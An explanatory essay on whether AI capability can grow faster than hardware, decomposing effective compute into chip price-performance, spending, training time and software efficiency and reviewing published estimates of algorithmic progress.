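# Can AI capability growth outpace hardware growth, and what would sustain it if it did

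## What it would mean for AI capability to outpace hardware

Most advances in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2012 have come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, developers start with random parameters, then repeatedly run the network on examples, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to reduce those errors. Running the finished network, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of additions and multiplications, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total is the compute that a system used.

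Compute comes from hardware, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A developer who wants more compute can buy better chips, buy more chips or run them for longer. How much a given amount of compute achieves depends on the algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and on the data the network learns from. Software progress is improvement in either. Capability is what the resulting system can do, for instance the share of exam questions it gets right or the length of a programming job it can finish.

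Hardware has improved steadily for decades. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If AI capability depended on chips alone, one could forecast it from the chip trend. If capability can grow faster than hardware, other factors must also be driving it, and those may last longer or run out sooner than improvements in hardware.

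### Converting capability into compute

Taken literally, the comparison between capability growth and hardware growth has no meaning, because the two share no unit. Hardware can be measured in the operations per second that a dollar of chips buys, and it is clear what doubling that means. Capability has many units, and most of them do not double in any useful sense. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study from the AI developer OpenAI, gives the example of accuracy. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though each is about five points, because the first cuts the error rate five-hundredfold and the second does not quite halve it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives the example of chess. As a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially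 while its Elo rating, the usual score of playing strength, grows linearly, so the same progress looks faster on one scale than on the other.

To compare capability growth with hardware growth, we can hold capability fixed and compare the compute that different methods need to reach it. If a 2020 method needs 10²² FLOP of training to reach some score and a 2024 method needs 10²¹, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C) such that the new algorithm, trained with C/f(C), matches the old one trained with C. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who uses 10²² FLOP to train with the 2024 method therefore has 10²³ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms, if the gain is still 10 at that scale.

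That last condition matters because there are two ways to compare a new method with an old one. Researchers can measure how little compute the new method needs to match an old result, which a small laboratory can afford to test. Or they can ask how much compute the old method would need to match the newest result. Effective compute properly means the second figure, but the training run needed to measure it is usually too expensive, so researchers extrapolate. The two comparisons agree only if f(C) is the same at every scale.

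The conversion also doesn't show how capable a system will be, because effective compute is only an input. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, leaves open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each further step needs a multiple of what the previous step needed. In the second case, effective compute could grow tenfold every year while a benchmark score rises by the same few points every year.

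### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that effective compute grows faster than hardware price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of chips buys. This claim is true but not very interesting, because it could hold without any technical progress. A developer that doubles its chip budget doubles its compute even if chips and algorithms stay the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI trends, estimates that the training compute of leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018, while the speed of the chips grew about 1.4-fold a year. The second figure measures speed per chip rather than per dollar, but chip prices would have had to fall by two-thirds every year for price-performance to keep up.

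The middle claim is that capability grows faster than the growth in total physical compute would explain. Gains from buying more chips therefore don't count as evidence for it. Better evidence is a matched pair of models from different years, with about the same training compute but different scores. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same training compute. In any such pair, though, the developer may have tuned the newer model to the exam. The newer model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger one (distillation), whose training compute the comparison leaves out, or it may use far more inference compute on each question. A matched pair supports the middle claim only to the extent that someone has checked for these possibilities.

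The strong claim is that capability keeps growing with compute held fixed. The direct test would be to freeze a developer's compute for several years, but leading developers have kept adding compute, so the evidence is indirect. According to the same newsletter, capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which supports the claim. Evidence against it comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who find that the gain from the last decade's largest change in network design grows with the compute used. This would mean that developers with small compute budgets saw much less progress than those with large ones.

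It also matters which compute is fixed, because developers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. A developer could keep the final run the same size, triple the compute it uses for experiments, and find better methods. Its models would improve at fixed training compute, but this would not show that progress would continue if total compute were fixed.

### The growth identity

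The factors fit together in one equation:

effective compute = price-performance × spending × training time × software efficiency

Multiplying operations per second per dollar by dollars of chips and seconds of training gives operations. Software efficiency is a pure number that equals 1 in the base year. The equation is true by definition if "spending" means the value of the chips in the training run and price-performance is based on the speed they actually deliver. In practice, chips reach only a fraction of their rated speed, and that fraction can change. Epoch AI considered this fraction as an extra factor, found a slight upward trend of about 1.1 times a year in the 22 models with usable figures, and left it out.

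The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. In a hypothetical year, a dollar buys chips that are 1.5 times as fast, the developer spends twice as much on them, the training run lasts 1.25 times as long, and software becomes 3 times as efficient. Physical compute then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.75, and effective compute grows by a factor of 3.75 × 3 = 11.25.

Measuring how much each factor contributed requires logarithms. The percentage gains in this example (50, 100, 25 and 200) add up to 375%, but effective compute grew by 1,025%, and there is no fair way to divide the difference among the factors. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and each factor's base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings it supplies.

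| Factor | Growth in the year (invented) | Doublings | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 0.585 | 17% |
| Spending | 2× | 1.000 | 29% |
| Training time | 1.25× | 0.322 | 9% |
| Software efficiency | 3× | 1.585 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 3.492 | 100% |

In this year the weak claim holds by a wide margin (11.25 against 1.5), and it would hold even if software efficiency had not improved (3.75 against 1.5). The middle claim depends entirely on the 3x gain in software efficiency. The strong claim concerns what happens to that gain when the other factors stop growing. The identity can't settle this, because it would hold even if software efficiency rose only when spending did.

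The invented numbers are realistic. Genewein and colleagues use annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, with no separate term for training time. These also multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. Epoch AI applies the same logarithmic method to physical compute alone, with median annual growth factors of 1.41 for chip speed, 1.69 for the number of chips and 1.53 for training time. Chip speed therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in physical compute, the number of chips for two-fifths and longer training for a third.

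Training length has the nearest limit. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects runs for the largest language models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, any growth in physical compute has to come from better chips or more spending.

### Where the comparison came from

People were comparing progress in algorithms with progress in hardware before the current wave of AI. In 2010 the US president's science advisers publicised an example from Martin Grötschel, a Berlin optimisation specialist. He used linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one benchmark planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold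 speed-up. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for 61% of the gain.

This was a single problem, and Grace thought it very likely that the choice of example favoured a large speed-up. Later work partly supports her. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared old and new solver software across many problems. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Better algorithms had made solvers about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for the harder variant in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They add that the averages vary greatly and considerably understate algorithmic progress, because the old software could not solve many of the problems in any reasonable time, so no speed-up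 can be calculated for those.

Grace's own survey, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found smaller gains than the famous example. Across the areas she examined, algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so algorithms at best kept pace. Chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for about half. Solvers for whole-number planning problems doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. But programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, improved by only 5 to 15% a year in recent competitions. Selection explains part of this spread, because the planning problems drew attention for having sped up, whereas the competitions set their tests in advance. Grace gives more weight to tests set in advance.

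*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared algorithmic and hardware progress by running modern satisfiability solvers on twenty-year-old computers and twenty-year-old solvers on modern ones. The two setups solved similar numbers of problems, and the paper concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) reviews this literature and finds that algorithmic progress is often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years, though the rate varies widely between fields and problem sizes.

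Hernandez and Brown applied the method to neural networks, using the 2012 image classifier AlexNet as their baseline. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with about 1.4 under Moore's law.

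The measured gain of 44 depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. A larger bias understates the gain. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, which could not have reached its accuracy without far more compute. Hernandez and Brown suspected that first-time achievements like this account for more algorithmic progress than the savings that follow.

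They then combined the two trends, in a passage they call more speculative than the rest. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives an increase in effective compute of about 7.5 million-fold. This is sound only if the efficiency gain, measured at AlexNet's modest scale, carries over to the largest training runs.

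Even taken at face value, the product comes to about 22.8 doublings, of which algorithms supplied only 4.6, or a fifth. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, supplied 3. The remaining 15 or so, two-thirds of the total, came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel. Algorithms were overtaking Moore's law in this period, but both contributed much less than the growth in budgets.

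### The bill

Spending is the only factor in the identity that somebody has to pay for again every year. A budget that doubles annually is 32 times larger after five years and about 1,000 times larger after ten. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, or growth of about 4 times a year, against 3 times for OpenAI. Investors can cover a few hundred million dollars on a promise, and tens of billions for a while if they expect customers to pay back more later. Eventually, though, either revenue has to grow about as fast as spending, or spending has to slow to the pace of revenue.

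In the invented year above, if spending stayed flat and training time had reached its limit, the remaining factors would be 1.5 × 3, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 instead of 11.25. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for a fixed AI workload and conclude that the cost of running it would still fall at least fourfold a year if investment stopped growing.

Both calculations assume that hardware and software will keep improving at the old rate without the extra money, which is doubtful. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this increase had probably helped sustain the rate of algorithmic progress they measured. They also cite economists who found that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI software follows the same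 pattern, a shortfall in revenue would slow research as well as chip purchases.

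## Measuring hardware improvement separately from spending

To separate better chips from more chips, we need a growth rate for hardware that does not depend on anyone's budget. Researchers estimate this rate by picking a performance measure, fixing the number format, choosing a price and fitting a trend. Each step can change the result considerably.

### From chip specifications to a growth rate

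The usual measures are operations per second per chip, per watt and per dollar. Speed per chip is the easiest to look up, but it overstates hardware improvement the most, because part of the gain comes from building more expensive chips. Epoch AI compares two chips from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips: the P100, launched in 2016, and the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Over nine years, this works out to annual growth of about 1.8 times in speed, 1.2 times in price and 1.5 times in performance per dollar.

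Operations per watt matters most where electricity is the scarce input, and it favours chips that save power even if they cost more. The growth identity requires operations per dollar. But prices include profit, so by this measure a seller that cuts its margin appears to have made a technical advance.

Measured hardware improvement also depends on the number format. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, and arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less exact. Epoch AI notes that peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second will typically perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 8 bits therefore overstates the improvement about twofold.

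One remedy is to compare all chips in a single number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are exact to about seven decimal places, but this leaves out the faster formats that many newer chips offer. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* used 16-bit numbers and found that speed per chip grew 36% a year. New formats and circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic of neural networks added further gains. Epoch AI's current series instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so the chip in the example scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second in either format.

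The price can be what a buyer pays for the chip or for a complete server, or what a customer pays to rent. In one series, Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-chip server by eight, so the figure includes networking equipment. Its current series uses the purchase price of the chip alone, in constant 2025 dollars. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so those chips have no ordinary sale price, and Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers. This makes the chips look cheap. Google's TPU v6e had 5.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024, but some of that advantage exists because only the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin.

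Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar for the whole market by adding up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by the money spent on them. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion. They spent $32.0 billion on the GB300, which offered 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and $15.5 billion on the GB200, which offered 1.76 times. The remaining $12.6 billion went to chips that averaged about 3.0 times. Overall, the average dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance as it would have if spent on H100s.

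Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of 40% a year. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to all twelve quarters and gets 49%, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Without the correction for inflation, the rate is 45%.

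Growth was very uneven around this average. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Neither period alone is a good basis for a forecast, since the first would have suggested that hardware had stalled and the second that it would improve a thousandfold in a decade. The nine years from the P100 to the GB300 support a rate near 1.5 times a year, as does the 1.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues give for the past six decades.

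The low prices assigned to Google's and Amazon's chips do not explain the growth either. For just the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose about 2.8-fold over the twelve quarters, slightly more than for the market as a whole.

### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI also found that the length of training runs grew about 1.4 times a year over the same period. Dividing 5 by 1.49 for price-performance and by 1.4 for training time leaves 2.4, the yearly growth in the value of the chips that developers devote to a run.

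| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.58 | 25% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 0.49 | 21% |
| Spending on chips (remainder) | 2.4× | 1.26 | 54% |
| Training compute | 5× | 2.32 | 100% |

Better chips therefore supply about a quarter of the growth. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, and in a sense all of it does, because using chips for longer also costs more. If so, the cost of a training run should grow about 3.4 times a year (2.4 × 1.4). Epoch AI's own estimate of growth in training costs is 3.5 times a year, which supports this breakdown.

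Spending growth reflects both the number of chips bought and the price of each. If chip prices rise 20% a year, as they did between the P100 and the GB300, then 2.4-fold annual growth in spending buys about twice as many chips each year. Counting chips doesn't capture the extra compute gained when buyers also switch to more powerful ones. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

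The shares are quite uncertain. The price-performance trend starts in 2023 and the other two in 2020, so the split assumes that price-performance improved at the same rate before 2023. With each interval at the end that gives spending the smallest share (training compute at 4, price-performance at 1.66 and training time at 1.5), the value of the chips grows only 1.6 times a year and accounts for 34% of the growth in training compute, slightly less than better chips do. At the opposite ends, it grows 3.4 times a year and accounts for 68%.

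The breakdown also depends on which models are counted. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI followed the ten largest models at each point in time. When it followed only the five largest, the share of growth from the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%, so developers of the very largest models have relied more on buying additional chips. For the period since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year and attributes most of it to increased spending.

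Applying the same division to Epoch AI's chip sales data gives very different results for two different years, so spending does not necessarily dominate in every year or across the whole market.

| | Late 2023 to late 2024 | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| Compute sold | 3.6× | 2.8× |
| Share from better chips | 29% | 57% |

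In the second year, better chips contributed more than extra spending. Splitting growth between the two over a single year mostly reflects where that year falls in the product cycle, so a sound estimate has to span at least one full change of chip generation. Epoch AI's newest data has the same problem. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. There are hints of a slowdown, but this could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, enters the sales figures.

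### Supercomputers and developers' budgets

Pilz and colleagues (2025) studied AI supercomputers, the large clusters of chips on which developers train models. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, while their power requirements and hardware costs doubled. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's report, reproduces Epoch AI's chart for 2019 to 2025. In that chart, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which together account for the 2.5.

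The share of this growth attributed to better chips depends on the measure. Performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, which would make better chips responsible for half of the growth. But if total performance grows 2.5-fold while cost doubles, performance per dollar grows only 1.25-fold, and better chips are responsible for about a quarter. The two measures differ because chips became more expensive. Performance per watt also grew 1.25-fold a year, so newer chips used more electricity too.

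The 1.25 from the supercomputer data is well below the 1.49 from chip sales, probably partly because the supercomputer data end early in 2025, when buyers had only begun to switch to Blackwell. The supercomputer data also use 16-bit performance, whereas the sales series adjusts for format. In both sources, about three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending.

Developers' budgets show a similar pattern. Epoch AI puts growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, counting research and serving customers as well as training. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) reports a leaked total of $7.3 billion for Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025. Compared with Epoch AI's figure for 2023, that is growth of 4.1 times a year, close to Epoch AI's rate for Anthropic.

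A yearly compute bill already reflects how long the chips run, so this calculation needs no separate term for time. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much compute every year, Anthropic's compute would grow about 6 times a year and OpenAI's about 4.5 times. Better chips would account for 22% of the growth at Anthropic and 27% at OpenAI. The assumption about what each dollar buys is very uncertain, because AI developers rent much of their compute, and rents need not follow the purchase price of chips.

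### Peak speed, achieved speed and number formats

The price-performance series uses peak speed, the maximum on a chip's specification sheet. A chip's actual speed depends on the software, how fast memory can supply data, and the network between chips. Suppose a new chip has twice the peak speed of an old one but spends more time waiting for data, so it runs at 30% of its peak while the old chip ran at 40%. The new chip is then 1.5 times as fast in practice, and comparing peak speeds overstates that ratio by a third.

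Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's index for inference accounts for memory and communication between chips, which peak speed does not measure. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, long conversations fill a chip's fast memory with stored intermediate results, which the system has to move efficiently between machines and into slower memory. A chip with more memory and better connections can therefore be far more useful for such work, even if it performs no more operations per second.

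Number formats cause a different problem when we divide growth in training compute between hardware and spending. Researchers count an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, but in the price-performance series an 8-bit operation counts half as much. If developers had moved all their training from 16 bits to 8 over four years, their training compute would have grown by an extra factor of 1.19 a year. The hardware series would not show this growth, so we would wrongly attribute it to spending. Actual chip spending would then have grown 2.0 times a year, not the estimated 2.4. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5 times a year is evidence against an error that large.

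The opposite mistake is to rate every chip at its fastest number format. A move from 16 bits to 4 would then appear as a fourfold hardware gain even if the chip were no faster at any given precision. Lower precision saves time and money, but only if researchers find training methods that tolerate the rounding errors. It is reasonable to count the saving as either hardware or software progress, as long as it enters the growth identity only once.

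### How a dollar can buy less while chips improve

Epoch AI's price-performance series gives one price per chip, except for the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It therefore leaves out most price changes after a chip's launch, including those caused by shortages, which became important in 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* reports that the spot price of compute (the price for immediate rental without a long contract) rose more than 40% from its low in February. Large customers paid even more. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) also describes Anthropic as paying higher prices for scarce capacity.

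The compute a renter gets per dollar is proportional to the chip's price-performance divided by its yearly rent as a fraction of its purchase price. If price-performance rises by a factor of 1.49 in a year and the rent fraction rises by a factor of 1.4, the renter gets 1.49 / 1.4, or about 6% more compute per dollar. If the rent fraction doubles instead, the renter gets about 25% less. The chips improve by the same amount in both cases, and the difference goes to their owners through higher rent.

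Some evidence suggests that developers are already in this position. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that AI laboratories' compute grows about threefold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's spending figures, this would mean that the amount of compute a dollar buys stayed the same at OpenAI and fell by a quarter each year at Anthropic. The calculation is weak evidence about either company, because the threefold figure is a round number for laboratories in general, from a post written under a two-hour limit. But it does show why spending growth alone cannot be used to measure compute growth. Capital expenditure at five large technology companies rose 118% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), and part of any such increase can go to higher prices.

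Component shortages can also raise the purchase price. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data close by. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and the advanced packaging that joins the parts, rather than the logic dies, as the bottleneck on AI chip production in 2025.

Rising memory prices could cancel out the gains from a better chip design. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000, of which $5,000 pays for memory. Its successor is 1.6 times as fast and has twice as much memory, and the other costs stay the same. If memory prices hold steady, the new chip costs $35,000 and delivers 37% more performance per dollar than the old one. If memory prices triple, it costs $55,000 and delivers 13% less performance per dollar.

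## Estimating how fast AI software improves

A dollar buys roughly 1.5 times as much computing speed each year. To tell whether software improves faster than that, researchers have to infer its growth rate from finished models, using each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of its capability. Most of the literature calls the result algorithmic progress, although it includes the effect of better data.

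Some researchers estimate the rate at which AI software improves by tracking the least compute needed to reach a chosen score. Others fit a statistical model to capability, compute and time together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this rate in a model of AI research that speeds itself up, and finds that published estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input.

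### Tracking the least compute that reaches a score

This method is simple enough to carry out with a spreadsheet:

1. Choose a score on a benchmark or a combined index.
2. List every model that reaches it, with its release date and training compute.
3. Keep the first model, and each later one that used less compute than all the models before it. Drop the rest.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.
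5. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10ˢ a year. Repeat for other scores and take a median or an average.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates from Epoch AI's database. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 20, in March 2023. By September 2025, 51 models had reached it, and eight of them lay on the line of falling compute. Along that line, the compute needed to score 20 fell 8.6-fold a year. The rate was very different for other scores.

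| Score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period of the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median over all the scores is 16 times a year. The 60 in the title is an average of the slopes, using weights Scher chose by judgement. It depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, without which the same weights give about 25 times a year. After also considering other studies, Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

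In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index, using an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the analysis, predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth of DeepSeek's figure. A fair test of either prediction would score the newer models on the 2025 version of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes over time.

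### Fitting capability to compute and time

The statistical approach resembles how economists measure productivity. They estimate how much output should have grown from extra labour and capital, and attribute the rest to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this comparison, since software progress is usually measured as the increase in capability that training compute doesn't explain. Any error in the assumed effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of software progress.

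*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors shrink as developers enlarge the model and its training data. It augments this law with efficiency terms that grow over time:

L = E + A / (N e^(α′(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(β′(Y − Y₀)))^β

- L is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions of the next piece of text. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in the training data.
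- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the release year and Y₀ a base year.
- α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data.

This equation adds two exponential factors to the ordinary scaling law, so a model released a year later behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so software progress multiplies effective compute by e^(α′ + β′) each year.

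The data cover 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version sets E to zero because the data were not enough to estimate it. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

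Extending this rate backwards gives a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. The paper warns against taking that figure literally, because its data show no gain of even 10,000 times. Probably nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to test the estimate.

Loss on old text collections says little about recent models, which can write software and solve mathematics problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore built a common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

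C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a single developer had built with the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough information: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

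With k fixed, b for every other model follows from its score and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Keeping the score constant as b rises means dividing F by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This implies that software improved about sixfold a year, but the central estimates from the three families were 5, 4 and 20, and the range including statistical error was 1 to 50. When k is smaller, the method attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software.

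Ho and colleagues also report what happens under other reasonable choices:

| Choice | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, without distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Models with the best software, not the highest capability | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, tracking the highest capability | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k and the time trend fitted together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
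| Least compute that reaches a capability level | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting one line through all of them counts some of the software gains as compute gains. Fitting k and the time trend together is meant to separate the two, but compute has grown so steadily that the data give little basis for telling them apart.

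### What the estimates add up to

The most recent large dataset points to slower progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They used a regression to relate each score to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold per year.

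That figure is less certain than one might expect from the number of models. The whole gain appears between the first and second of three periods. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the full span fell to 2.2-fold and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain. But their regression treats each developer's advantage as fixed, so improvements that only one developer made over time don't count as shared progress. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

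Anson Ho, the 2025 paper's lead author, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is that AI software improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He based this figure on judgement rather than calculating it from a model. It is higher than most of the central estimates partly because it is meant to cover all of training, including post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

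| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, loss on text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined capability scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Least compute at each index score, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 20× own estimate | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, MMLU-Pro | About 3.5×, converted from 7.5× over the period | None given |
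| Epoch AI | Review of the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Official and academic summaries report different parts of this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, from the 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures between 3 and 4 times a year, but they can't confirm one another because they don't measure the same thing. One is the 2024 estimate, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is for the falling price of running models.

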